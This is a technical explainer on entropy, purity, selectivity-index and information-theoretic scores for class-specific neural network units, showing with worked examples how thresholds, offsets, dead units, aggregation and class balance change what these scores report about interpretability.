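# Entropy and purity scores for class-specific activations, and their limits as measures of interpretability

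## What these scores measure, and what "interpretable" could mean

Entropy and purity scores measure how narrowly one part of a neural network responds to inputs that people have sorted into classes, such as photographs of cats, dogs and trucks. A part that is active almost entirely for cats gets low entropy and high purity, while a part that is about equally active for every class gets high entropy and low purity. Purity is the largest class's share of the activity, while entropy takes into account how the activity is spread across all the classes. Researchers use these scores to choose parts of a network to examine more closely, and some average them to rank layers or whole models. They often treat concentration on a few classes as a sign of interpretability, meaning roughly that a person could understand what the part does. Whether they are right to do so depends on what the scores measure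 and on which of several things they mean by "interpretable".

### From activations to class shares

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. Each layer computes new numbers from the previous layer's output, until the last layer gives an answer such as "cat". In the simplest kind of layer, each number is one neuron's activation for the input. Image networks mostly use convolutional layers, in which a small filter slides across the picture and computes the strength of its response at each position. These responses form a grid of numbers called a feature map, and the output of one filter is called a channel.

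Researchers usually average a channel's feature map to get a single number. For instance, *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* (2020) defines a unit as one feature map and averages its activation over all positions. Here "unit" means a neuron, a channel averaged in this way, or a feature of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct activations from a sparse combination of many learned features.

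A class is a label attached to an input. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, has ten classes, each a kind of object. *TopK Language Models* (2025) instead treats every token (a word or piece of a word) in a language model's vocabulary as its own class and measures how a neuron's activity spreads over the vocabulary.

*An Information-theoretic Visual Analysis Framework for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Shen and Shen, 2020) arranges everything a convolutional network produces in one array, indexed by input, layer, channel and stage of training. Fixing the layer and the stage of training and averaging each map leaves a table with a row for every input and a column for every unit. The architecture no longer matters once the data are in this table, so the definitions in *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) leave it out.

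Suppose the table has three rows for cats and three for dogs, and one unit's column contains 8, 10 and 9 for the cats and 0, 3 and 0 for the dogs. Averaging within each class gives 9 and 1, the unit's class-conditional mean activations. Dividing each mean by their total gives 0.9 and 0.1, the unit's class distribution. Doing the same for every column produces a new table with one row per unit and one column per class, where each row sums to one.

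Averaging hides how a unit's activations vary within a category. A unit with activations of 27, 0 and 0 on the cats has the same mean of 9, and so the same row, as one that responds steadily to all three. *Dendrites endow artificial neural networks with accurate, robust and parameter-efficient learning* (2024) instead fills the row by counting how many images of each category push a node above zero. By this count, the example unit responds to three cats and one dog, so its shares become 0.75 and 0.25 even though its activations are the same.

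### Entropy, divergence and mutual information

Claude Shannon defined entropy in 1948, in *Mathematical Theory of Communication*, as a measure of how uncertain an outcome is when only the probabilities of the possible outcomes are known:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

With base-2 logarithms, entropy is measured in bits. Two outcomes with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.47 bits, while an even split gives 1 bit and certainty gives 0. Entropy is zero only when one outcome has all the probability, rises with any shift towards equality, and reaches its maximum of log n when all n outcomes are equally likely. It changes slowly near the maximum, so a mild preference for one outcome barely lowers it, and a split of 0.6 to 0.4 still gives 0.97 bits.

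Class entropy is this formula applied to a unit's class distribution. The shares in that distribution divide up an amount of activity, so they are not quite probabilities in Shannon's sense. But if every class has the same number of inputs, a class's share can be read as the probability that a small portion of the unit's total activity, picked at random, came from an input of that class. Low class entropy means that the class is easy to guess.

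Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution P departs from another, Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and its value can depend on their order. The divergence of the example unit's shares from an even split is 0.53 bits, which equals the maximum entropy minus the unit's entropy. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.74 bits. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, instead use the divergence to compare a unit's activations on one class with its activations overall.

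Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If T is a unit's activation and Y the class,

I(T;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|T)

where H(Y|T) is the average uncertainty about the class that remains once the activation is known. Take the six photographs again and look only at whether the unit is on or off. Beforehand the class is a coin toss, 1 bit. If the unit is off, the picture must be a dog and no uncertainty remains. If it is on, the picture is a cat three times out of four, which leaves 0.81 bits. The unit is on for four pictures of the six, so on average 0.54 bits remain and the mutual information is 0.46 bits. Real activations take many values and have to go into bins before anyone can do this sum; Amjad and colleagues found that two bins gave much the same results as finer ones.

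The guessing game for mutual information is therefore different. The guesser sees the unit's activation on a whole input, even when the unit is inactive. Inactivity can be informative, but class entropy doesn't account for it.

### Four claims behind one word

Calling a unit interpretable because of its class entropy could mean that the unit is specific to a class, that a person can say what it responds to, that its activation carries information about the label, or that the network's outputs depend on it. Class entropy measures specificity, more or less by construction, but the other claims need separate evidence.

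Describability is the easiest to distinguish from specificity. A unit that detects stripes might respond to zebras, tigers, deckchairs and barcodes, and anyone who saw the images that activate it most strongly could name the pattern at once. If ten classes out of a hundred have stripes and the unit's activity divides evenly among them, its class entropy is 3.3 bits, half the maximum. Another unit might respond to a single breed of dog through a mixture of patterns that nobody can describe, and its class entropy would be zero.

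Stripes are a realistic example. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) defines interpretability as a match between a unit and a concept that people have labelled in images, and its list of concepts includes 47 textures and 11 colours alongside 584 objects. The paper tests its automatic labels on AlexNet, an early image network, here trained to recognise scenes. Colours and textures dominate the network's early layers and appear in pictures of almost any scene. Human raters agreed with earlier descriptions of 57 of the 96 units in the first layer, but they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels for those first-layer units, against 71% in the fifth layer, because the list of concepts covered low-level patterns poorly. A unit that people can recognise may therefore fail this test because the list lacks the matching concept.

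In some applications, designers want features that several classes share. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *IViT*, built a classifier for six skin diseases and scored it on "class-independence", which is one minus the average purity (the share of the largest class). Their model assigns papules, crusting and erythema (reddened skin) to both acne and atopic dermatitis, and they argue that clinicians also reason from general signs to specific ones.

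Describability does not require classes. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) measures it in a language model by having a second model, GPT-4o mini, describe a neuron from the passages that activate it most. GPT-4o mini then uses only that description to predict which of twenty new passages activate the neuron (ten do). Accuracy averaged 0.866 over 100 neurons, where guessing would give 0.5. One neuron responds to planning verbs and another to loud noises, and neither category had to be on a list of labels beforehand.

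Low entropy is usually treated as a sign that a neuron is interpretable. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) ranks neurons in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, by the entropy of the features found in the images that activate each neuron most strongly. It puts the lowest-entropy neurons first as "more likely to encode disentangled, semantically meaningful features". This is a reasonable way to decide which neurons to look at first, but using the ranking as evidence that those neurons are interpretable assumes the link between low entropy and interpretability that needs to be shown.

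Information about the label behaves differently from the other scores. The table shows four hypothetical units, each either fully on or fully off, in a network with ten equally common classes.

| The unit is on for | Class entropy (maximum 3.32 bits) | Mutual information with the class |
|---|---|---|
| every input of one class | 0 | 0.47 bits |
| every input of nine classes | 3.17 bits | 0.47 bits |
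| every input of five classes | 2.32 bits | 1.00 bit |
| 1% of the inputs of one class | 0 | 0.003 bits |

Class entropy measures how selective a unit is, which differs from how much information it carries about the class. A unit that is on for everything except frogs identifies frogs as well as a unit that is on only for frogs, but their class entropies are at opposite ends of the scale. The most informative unit is on for half the classes and off for the other half. A unit that almost never responds can have a perfect class entropy but be nearly useless for telling classes apart. *ConceptTracer* (2026) scores the two properties separately. For a given neuron and concept, saliency is the normalised mutual information between them, and selectivity is the fraction of the neuron's total saliency that belongs to that concept.

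A layer's units can also become harder to describe without the layer losing information. Bau and colleagues rotated the 256 units of AlexNet's fifth layer, so that each new unit was a random mixture of the old ones. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. The rotated layer could still distinguish everything the original could, because the rest of the network can undo the rotation. The experiment doesn't establish whether the same holds for single units, because a rotation also changes how much each one reveals about the class.

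Entropy and purity scores do not measure whether the network relies on a unit. A unit may respond to only one class, and its activation may clearly indicate that class, even if later layers do not use it. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) distinguishes activations, which characterise what a unit detects, from relevance scores, which trace an output back through the network and so also reflect how later layers use the unit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, notes that entropy, mutual information and KL divergence are useful but do not directly establish causal mechanisms. Establishing these requires intervening on the network, usually by ablation, which means fixing a unit's activation at zero and seeing what the network loses. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chouman, Sasaki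 and colleagues, 2026) uses class entropy to match the filters of a CIFAR-10 network with classes, and ablation to check whether the filters matter.

### Other quantities that go by the name of activation entropy

Shannon's entropy formula works for any set of shares that add up to one, and researchers have applied it to several sets unrelated to classes.

One version divides the shares among the neurons of a layer. Wang and Chen (2019), in *Neurons Activation Visualization and Information Theoretic Analysis*, average each neuron's output over the images of one class, convert the averages into shares with the softmax function (which makes any list of numbers positive and sum to one), and take the entropy. Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, compute the entropy for one input at a time. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) uses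 each neuron's contribution to the network's performance instead of its activation. All three measure how many neurons in a layer take part, so they cannot show how many classes any one neuron serves. A low value can also be a bad sign, since Sun and colleagues associate it with an attack in which a slight alteration makes a network misclassify many different images.

Another version is the entropy of a single unit's output values, which measures how much the unit varies from input to input. *The Simpler The Better* (2024) uses the on/off form to find layers that can be removed from a network, and *Layer Collapse Can be Induced by Unstructured Pruning* (2024) averages it over a layer to estimate how close the layer is to a linear function. The calculation does not use class labels, so a unit that is on for a random half of every class scores 1 bit, the same as a unit that is on for exactly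 five classes out of ten. Amjad and colleagues, who also calculate this entropy, warn that a unit may vary a great deal with a feature that is irrelevant to the class. In their networks trained on handwritten digits, this entropy rises with depth. Wang and Chen's entropy falls with depth in well-trained networks, but it is a different quantity, so the two findings do not conflict.

For their skin-disease model, Li and colleagues compute entropy over the positions in a feature map, divide it by its maximum, subtract the result from one, and treat the answer as a score for how interpretable the feature is. The score measures how concentrated the activity is within a picture, so a filter that responds to one small spot in every image of every disease would score close to 1. Dividing by the maximum makes the score easier to confuse with normalised class entropy, because both then run from 0 to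 1. *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) separates the two properties in its training objective, which has one entropy term that pushes a filter towards a single category and another that pushes it towards a single place in the image.

The most distantly related score is the topological "feature entropy" of Zhao and Zhang (2021), in *Quantitative Performance Assessment of CNN Units via Topological Entropy Calculation*. They turn a feature map into a graph by adding connections from the strongest activation downwards, note the step at which the first hole appears in the resulting shape, and take the entropy of that step number over many images of one class. A low value means that the unit's spatial pattern is stable from image to image (one sentence in their introduction reverses this, but the definition and experiments are clear). Because they calculate the score separately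 for each class, a unit could score well on all thousand classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and still have the highest possible class entropy.

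## How the scores are defined and what they reward

The table scores four example units in a network that sorts images into four equally common classes. Each unit's class-conditional means add up to 8, and the scores depend only on those means.

| Unit | Class means | Class entropy | Purity | Class selectivity index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 0, 0, 0 | 0 bits | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4, 4, 0, 0 | 1 bit | 0.5 | 0.5 |
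| C | 5, 1, 1, 1 | 1.55 bits | 0.625 | 0.67 |
| D | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 bits | 0.25 | 0 |

A class-specific unit has low entropy, high purity and a high selectivity index. All three scores rank A first and D last, but entropy ranks B above C, and the other two reverse that order.

### Why entropy disagrees with purity

Class entropy and purity are both computed from a unit's class distribution, in which pᵢ is the share of class i. Entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, and purity is the largest pᵢ.

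Some papers reverse the entropy score so that a higher score means a more class-specific unit. Chouman and colleagues use 1 − H/log(10) for their ten classes. With four classes, the formula becomes 1 − H/log(4), which gives 0.5 for B and 0.23 for C. Dividing by the maximum entropy also makes the score independent of the logarithm's base, which otherwise matters when comparing published figures because 1 bit equals 0.69 in natural logarithms.

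The class selectivity index comes from Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, who modelled it on indices that neuroscientists use for brain cells. With M for the highest class mean and R for the average of the other class means,

selectivity index = (M − R) / (M + R)

For unit B, M is 4 and R is (4 + 0 + 0)/3, or 1.33, so the score is 0.5. For unit C, M is 5 and R is 1, so the score is 0.67.

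The index looks quite different from purity, but it ranks units in the same order whenever the means are non-negative and the number of classes stays the same. Writing p for purity and n for the number of classes, a little algebra turns the index into

(np − 1) / ((n − 2)p + 1)

which always rises with p. So when purity and the selectivity index agree that one unit is more specific than another, the second score adds no evidence to the first. Both ignore how the activity outside the top class is arranged.

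Entropy does take that arrangement into account. It splits into two parts:

H = h(p) + (1 − p) × (entropy of the remaining shares)

Here h(p) is the entropy of a two-way split between the top class and everything else. It is nearly the same for B (1 bit) and C (0.95 bits). The other half of B's activity all belongs to one class, so it adds nothing, but the remaining 37.5% of C's activity is spread evenly over three classes, which adds 0.59 bits and gives C the higher entropy. A unit with means of 4, 1.33, 1.33 and 1.33 would have the same purity and selectivity index as B, but its entropy would be 1.79 bits.

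Entropy therefore favours units that respond to few classes, while purity favours units with one class well ahead of the rest. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of classes, which is 2 for B and 2.9 for C. C is easier to name after a single class, but B is easier to describe by listing every class that activates it. Neither ordering is wrong, but the units selected by one score may not be the ones the other would select.

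Morcos and colleagues warn that their index would be low for a unit that carries a little information about every class. Purity and negative entropy would also be low for such a unit.

Small changes to the index also alter its range. *Feature contamination* (2024) replaces R with the average over all classes, including the favourite. Unit A then scores (8 − 2)/(8 + 2), or 0.6, although it responds to a single class. The maximum with n classes is (n − 1)/(n + 1), which is close to 1 for a thousand classes but only 0.6 for four, so values from the two versions are not interchangeable.

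### Frequencies and firing thresholds

Class means don't determine how often a unit is active. If the four units respond steadily, C has an activation of 5 on every image of its favourite class and 1 on every other image. If they instead respond intermittently, with an activation of either 8 or 0, C must be active on five-eighths of the images in its favourite class and one-eighth of those in each other class to keep the same means. B must be active on half the images in two classes, and D on a quarter of the images in every class. A is the same in both cases.

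*Language-Specific Neurons* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) computes class entropy from activation frequencies, treating each language as a class. For each neuron, it finds the fraction of each language's tokens on which the neuron's activation exceeds zero, divides these fractions by their sum, and takes the entropy of the result. The paper also defines a version that uses mean activations, so the same neuron can have two different entropies.

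If the four units are intermittent, their frequencies are proportional to their means and the two entropies are equal. If the units are steady, C is above zero on every image, so its frequency entropy is 2 bits, the same as D's, and no longer reflects C's strong preference for one class. Raising the threshold from 0 to 3 removes the weak responses, and C's frequency entropy falls to zero, the same as A's.

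Even very faint activity can have this effect. If A had an activation of 0.01 on every image outside its class, its entropy from means would be only 0.04 bits, but its entropy from frequencies above zero would be 2 bits. A threshold of zero is natural for ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative values with zero and so often outputs exactly zero, but less natural for functions that rarely do. Amjad and colleagues use 0 for ReLU networks and 0.5 for sigmoid units, whose outputs lie between 0 and 1.

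### Mutual information and KL selectivity

Mutual information and KL selectivity both compare a unit's activations on one class with its activations on all inputs. Let P(T) be the overall distribution of the activation T, and P(T|y) its distribution on class y. Each class then has a divergence D(P(T|y) ‖ P(T)), which is large when the unit behaves unusually on that class. The two scores combine these divergences differently:

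mutual information = Σ P(y) × D(P(T|y) ‖ P(T))

KL selectivity = the largest D(P(T|y) ‖ P(T)) over all classes

Mutual information is the average of the class divergences and KL selectivity is the largest of them, so KL selectivity is an upper bound on mutual information. The two scores are equal whenever every class has the same divergence. For example, a unit that is on for one of two equally common classes and off for the other has a divergence of 1 bit for each class, so both scores are 1 bit. Amjad and colleagues prove the upper bound, but their additional claim that the scores are equal only when both are zero is too strong.

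The intermittent version of B shows the calculation. It is on for a quarter of all images. On each of its two active classes it is on half the time, and the divergence is

0.5 log₂(0.5/0.25) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.75) = 0.21 bits

On each class where B is silent, the divergence is log₂(1/0.75), or 0.42 bits. B's mutual information is the average divergence over the four classes, 0.31 bits, and its KL selectivity is the largest, 0.42 bits. The KL selectivity therefore comes from a class that never activates B, which may be unexpected for a score called selectivity. For C, the divergence is 0.45 bits on the favourite class and 0.07 bits on each of the others, so its mutual information is 0.16 bits and its KL selectivity is 0.45 bits.

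The next table gives the scores for both activity patterns, with a unit counted as on when its activation exceeds zero.

| Score, in bits | Activity | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency entropy | intermittent | 0 | 1 | 1.55 | 2 |
| Frequency entropy | steady | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Mutual information | intermittent | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Mutual information | steady | 0.81 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
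| KL selectivity | intermittent | 2 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0 |
| KL selectivity | steady | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With intermittent activity, mutual information ranks B above C, as entropy does, while KL selectivity gives the same ranking as purity. Steady C scores zero because it is always above the threshold, so whether it is on gives no information about the class. A threshold of 3 would give it 0.81 bits of mutual information and 2 bits of KL selectivity, the same as A.

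More bins avoid this problem but need more data. Amjad and colleagues found that two bins, split by a single threshold, were usually enough. But in a sigmoid network trained on pictures of clothing, they needed more bins to detect a rise in KL selectivity from the first hidden layer to the second.

Amjad and colleagues also define a "labelled" mutual information, which measures how much the activation reveals about whether an input belongs to a single class, such as whether the image shows a cat, and takes the highest value across classes. For the intermittent units, B scores 0.12 bits and C scores 0.16, the reverse of their order on ordinary mutual information. B is good at separating one pair of classes from another pair, but a score based on a single class misses part of that information. The two information scores therefore disagree in the same way as entropy and purity.

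The selectivity scores in *In Search of Grandmother Cells* and *ConceptTracer* divide information, rather than activity, among concepts. A concept that reliably silences a neuron can therefore have a large share, even though its share of the class distribution would be zero. The shares also tend to be larger when there are fewer concepts.

### Scores from the strongest images

Many studies compute entropy or purity from only the images that activate a unit most. The label entropy of Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, is of this kind. Their sparse autoencoder analyses CLIP's image network, which divides each picture into 196 patches. They average a feature's activation over the patches and keep the k images with the highest averages as its reference images. If sᵢ is the summed activation of the reference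 images with label i, then

pᵢ = sᵢ / Σ sⱼ

label entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

This uses sums where class entropy uses class means, so a label with more reference images tends to get a larger share. It also leaves out every response weaker than those to the reference images. With sixteen reference images, the entropy cannot exceed 4 bits, however many classes the dataset has.

Leaving out weak responses can reverse a ranking. When the four example units respond steadily, the strongest images for C all come from the class it responds to most strongly, so its label entropy is zero. B's strongest images are split evenly between two classes, so its label entropy is 1 bit. C therefore ranks above B, although B ranks above C when the calculation includes all the images.

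Lim and colleagues use label entropy to explore what kind of concept a feature represents. In their examples, an interpretable feature with low entropy responds to a specific class, while one with higher entropy responds to a visual style that many classes share. Entropy alone does not account for how similar the classes are. They add the standard deviation of the label numbers, because ImageNet orders its labels by meaning. A feature for dogs in general might have high entropy, since ImageNet has many breeds, but a low standard deviation, since the breeds have neighbouring numbers. A feature for the colour blue could have both high entropy and a high standard deviation.

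Purity also has a version that uses only the images that activate a unit most. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, define a unit's precision as the largest share of its top 60 images that belongs to one class, so 50 lamps among the 60 would give 0.83. This approximates a 2015 method in which Zhou and colleagues asked people to interpret the top 60 images and called a unit an object detector if its score exceeded 0.75.

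A high value leaves open how the unit treats the rest of the class. An ImageNet class has about 1,300 training images, so sixty of them are less than 5%, and a unit could have a top-image purity of 1 while ignoring all the others. Gale and colleagues therefore also compute maximum informedness, which looks for the class and threshold that maximise

recall + specificity − 1

Recall is the fraction of the class's images above the threshold, and specificity is the fraction of other images below it. With steady activity, C reaches 1 because a threshold of 3 perfectly separates the class it responds to most, while B reaches 0.67. With intermittent activity, C falls to 0.5 and B to 0.33 because both units fail to respond to many images of their classes, which top-image purity does not take into account.

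Images with several labels complicate the calculation. For each feature of a sparse autoencoder, *SPARC* (2025) takes the 10 to 100 images that activate it most strongly and defines purity as the fraction that contain the most frequent label. Because an image can contain both a person and a bicycle, the fractions for different labels can add up to more than one. The paper also warns that the labels are incomplete and may not match the concepts that the features represent, so purity alone cannot show whether a feature stands for one concept.

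A less drastic way to favour strong responses is to keep every image that activates the unit and weight it by its activation. Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, compare this with counting each image equally. For each feature, they find the class with the most activating images. Binary purity is that class's share of all activating images, and weighted purity is its share of the total activation. Steady C would have a binary purity of 0.25 and a weighted purity of 0.625.

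The gap between binary and weighted purity is also large in real features. Jacquier and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on a vision transformer, fixing the number of features active per image. With 128 active features, average binary purity was 0.065 and average weighted purity was 0.224. With 32, they were 0.244 and 0.417. The features had many weak activations outside their main class, and binary purity counts each of these as much as a strong one. A purity figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it covers all activations and how it weights them.

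Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, combine a cut-off with weighting. They keep at most 100 images, each with an activation of at least 70% of the unit's maximum. Each image's weight is its activation divided by that maximum, and a class's share is the sum of its weights divided by the sum of all the weights. They then count the smallest number of classes, M, whose shares together reach a chosen proportion of the activity. With N images,

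index = (N − M) / (N − 1)

The index is 1 when M is 1 and reaches zero only if M equals N, which requires every image to come from a different class. This makes it lenient. With 100 images, a unit with M = 20 still scores 0.81, and in a dataset with four classes even D could not score below 0.97. Rafegas and colleagues also call this a class selectivity index, but the same value on the two indices would describe very different units.

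### Offsets, negative values and positions

Dividing class means by their total makes entropy and purity independent of scale, so doubling all of a unit's activations changes neither. Adding a constant changes both. If every class mean of B rises by 1, the means become 5, 5, 1 and 1, and entropy rises from 1 to 1.65 bits. Adding 1 to A's class means raises its entropy from 0 to 1.21 bits, so by entropy, A with a constant background looks less specific than B without one. The selectivity index also falls, from 1 to 0.8 for A and from 0.5 to 0.36 for B.

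Adding a constant offset to a unit's activations can change its class entropy without adding any information about the classes. Mutual information and KL selectivity stay the same if the thresholds move by the same amount, because the activations still distinguish the same inputs. Differences in class entropy between two networks may therefore reflect their activation functions. For example, a sigmoid unit's output is always positive, while a ReLU unit's output can be exactly zero.

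Negative activations are a worse problem because they can make shares negative or the total zero. Means of 4, −1, −1 and −1 sum to 1, which gives "shares" of 4, −1, −1 and −1, for which entropy is undefined. For the same means, the selectivity index is (4 + 1)/(4 − 1), or 1.67, outside the range of 0 to 1 that Morcos and colleagues state. That range holds for their networks because they apply ReLU to every layer except the output.

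*Feature contamination* uses the index on networks with negative values, including layers with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU whose output can dip to about −0.17. It puts absolute values in the denominator to keep the result between 0 and 1. But whenever the highest class mean is positive and the average over classes is negative, the score is almost exactly 1, however small the difference between them. A unit with means of 0.1, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.1 therefore scores almost exactly 1, while unit A scores 0.6.

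Other ways of handling negative class means have their own side effects. Subtracting the lowest class mean from all of them makes them non-negative, but it also removes any real background activity. Softmax avoids negative shares and is unaffected by adding a constant to every mean, but its result depends on the scale of the means. It gives unit C an entropy of 0.38 bits and unit B 1.13 bits, which reverses their order. If C's means were a tenth as large, its softmax entropy would be 1.98 bits. Frequencies are never negative, which is an advantage in language models with smooth activation functions, but using them again requires choosing a threshold.

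Scoring a convolutional channel also requires a way to reduce its activation map to one number. Suppose the map has 100 positions. For a picture of a ladybird, one position has an activation of 10 and the rest are zero. For a picture of grass, every position has an activation of 1. Averaging gives 0.1 for the ladybird and 1 for the grass, so the channel appears to respond more strongly to grass. Taking the maximum gives 10 and 1, so it appears to respond more strongly to ladybirds. The entropy is 0.44 bits in both cases, so the score alone does not show which class has the higher value.

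Averaging favours patterns that cover much of the image, while taking the maximum favours strong local ones. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, average after applying the activation function, so that negative values do not cancel positive ones. Lim and colleagues average over patches to choose reference images, but to analyse whole classes they count the patches with an activation above 0.2. Counting also favours widespread patterns, but it ignores how far activations exceed the threshold.

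### Dead units

A dead unit has zero activation on every input, so computing its shares or its selectivity index means dividing zero by zero. Software usually avoids this by adding a tiny number, and the score depends on where that number is added. Leavitt and Morcos add 10⁻⁷ to the denominator of the selectivity index, which gives a dead unit a score of 0, the same score as a unit that responds equally to everything.

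The same repair has the opposite effect on entropy. Adding a tiny number to the denominator makes all of a dead unit's shares zero, so its entropy is also zero and it looks perfectly specific. Adding the number to each class mean instead makes the shares equal, which gives the maximum entropy.

Suppose a layer has 100 units, of which 30 are dead, and the live ones have an average normalised class entropy of 0.8. The layer's average is 0.56 if dead units count as zero, 0.86 if they count as one, and 0.8 if they are left out. A difference this large could easily change which of two layers seems more class-specific.

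Jacquier and colleagues average purity only over active features and report the number of dead ones separately. This is clearer, and excluding the dead features could hardly have mattered in their experiments, since at most about 260 of 8,192 were dead. Nearly dead units also need attention, because a unit that is active on a single image has zero entropy and a selectivity index of 1.

Tang and colleagues handle this with an activity floor. They take the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy and keep only those whose activation frequency is above a threshold for at least one language. The threshold is the 95th percentile of all activation frequencies in the model, which is 0.515 for the largest version of LLaMA-2. In tvkain's implementation for English and Basque, *lsn-analysis / identify.py*, the division gives no valid value for dead neurons. The activity floor then sets their entropy to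 infinity, so they cannot count as language-specific.

### From units to layers and models

A layer's score combines the scores of its units. The simplest method is to take their mean. Weighting the mean by each unit's total activity gives more active units more influence. The layer score can also be the share or number of units whose scores pass a threshold.

Two small layers show how much the choice matters. Layer 1 has one unit like A but ten times as active, and three units like D. Layer 2 has two units like A and eight like B.

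| Layer score | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | More class-specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean class entropy | 1.5 bits | 0.8 bits | Layer 2 |
| Activity-weighted mean | 0.46 bits | 0.8 bits | Layer 1 |
| Share of units below 0.5 bits | 25% | 20% | Layer 1 |
| Number of units below 0.5 bits | 1 | 2 | Layer 2 |

The scores for individual units are the same throughout, and the ranking of the layers changes only because the scores are combined differently. The threshold also matters, because including units with an entropy of exactly 1 bit leaves the share at 25% in layer 1 but raises it to 100% in layer 2.

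If the classes are equally common, the activity-weighted mean is the uncertainty that remains about the class after picking a small portion of the layer's total activity at random and learning which unit it came from. But the mean depends on how active each unit is, which can be arbitrary. In a ReLU network, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten doesn't change the network's output. It would change the weighted mean but none of the other three scores.

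The unweighted mean avoids this problem, but it gives a unit that barely responds the same weight as one that is active on half the dataset. A count of class-specific units grows with the width of the layer, so it is more suitable for measuring how many such units are available to study than for comparing layers of different sizes.

A model score also depends on how the layers are weighted. Leavitt and Morcos average the selectivity index within each layer and then across layers, so that deeper layers, which have more units, do not dominate the score. *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* does the same. In the network that Rafegas and colleagues studied, the five convolutional layers have 96, 256, 512, 512 and 512 channels. Pooling all the channels gives the first layer about 5% of the weight, whereas averaging by layer gives it 20%. Since class-specificity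 often rises with depth, the two methods can give noticeably different scores for the same network.

Leavitt and Morcos also leave out the output layer, because a network that classifies images must have class-specific units there. Including it would raise every model's score, especially for shallow networks, where one layer is a larger part of the average.

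## How class balance, class count and sample size change the scores

Adding photographs of one class, dropping a class or splitting a label in two can change a trained unit's class entropy, purity and selectivity index, even though the unit still responds to each photograph in the same way. Differences between published scores may therefore come from the datasets rather than the networks.

### Unequal class sizes

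Suppose a unit is active on 50% of the images in class A and 10% of those in class B. With 100 images of each class, it is active on 50 images of A and 10 of B, so A's share of the active images is 0.83 and the entropy is 0.65 bits. If B has 1,000 images instead, the same unit is active on 50 images of A and 100 of B. A's share falls to 0.33, the entropy rises to 0.92 bits, and B becomes the largest class in the unit's distribution.

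These are pooled estimates, which add up the activity over all images before working out each class's share. A class-averaged estimate first finds the unit's rate of activity within each class. It gives A a share of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or 0.83, however many images each class has. Tang and colleagues average within each language, while Lim and colleagues' label entropy pools the activations of a feature's reference images.

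The two estimates answer different questions. By Bayes' rule, the pooled share of A is

P(A | on) = P(on | A) P(A) / P(on)

which is the probability that an image comes from A, given that it activated the unit. This is the right quantity for someone who wants to use the unit as a detector on data with the same mix of classes. The class-averaged share is what the formula would give if all classes were equally common. It is better for describing the unit itself, and for comparing datasets, because the mix of classes is often an accident of how people collected the images.

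Pooling can make an unselective unit look specific. A unit that is active on 10% of every class has a class-averaged entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two classes. With ten times as many images of B as of A, its pooled entropy is 0.44 bits and its purity is 0.91, so it looks more specific than the unit that is selective for A. Measuring the KL divergence of the pooled shares from the dataset's class shares avoids this error. The unselective unit then scores zero, and the A-selective unit scores 0.33 bits with unequal classes and 0.35 with equal ones.

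Mutual information and KL selectivity also depend on class sizes. When B becomes ten times as common, the mutual information between the class and whether the unit is on falls from 0.15 to 0.06 bits, because A contributes less to an average over images. But KL selectivity rises from 0.17 to 0.54 bits, because B now dominates the unit's overall behaviour, so the unit's behaviour on A differs more from the overall behaviour.

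The usual correction is class-balanced resampling, which draws the same number of images from each class. Weighting each image by the inverse of its class's size has the same aim and keeps all the data. Neither method adds information about a rare class. Suppose A has only 20 images and the unit is active on 1% of both classes. It will probably be active on none of the 20, which gives an entropy of zero. About one time in six it will be active on exactly one, which gives an apparent rate of 5% and a share for A of 0.83, the same as for the unit that really prefers A.

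### The number of classes

Even when all classes are the same size, any single class is rare if there are many of them. Take a unit that is equally active on k of C classes and silent on the rest. If its mean on each active class is 1, the highest class mean M is 1. Of the other C − 1 classes, k − 1 also have a mean of 1, so their average R is (k − 1)/(C − 1). Putting these into the selectivity index gives

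(M − R) / (M + R) = (C − k) / (C + k − 2)

For fixed k, this approaches 1 as C grows. The table shows the results for k = 5, for a unit that is ten times as active on one class as on each of the others, and for a perfect detector, which is on for every image of one class and no others.

| Unit and score | C = 10 | C = 100 | C = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five equal classes: selectivity index | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
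| Five equal classes: class entropy | 2.32 bits | 2.32 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Five equal classes: normalised entropy | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| Ten times as active on one class: selectivity index | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Ten times as active on one class: class entropy | 2.50 bits | 6.46 bits | 9.95 bits |
| Ten times as active on one class: normalised entropy | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.998 |
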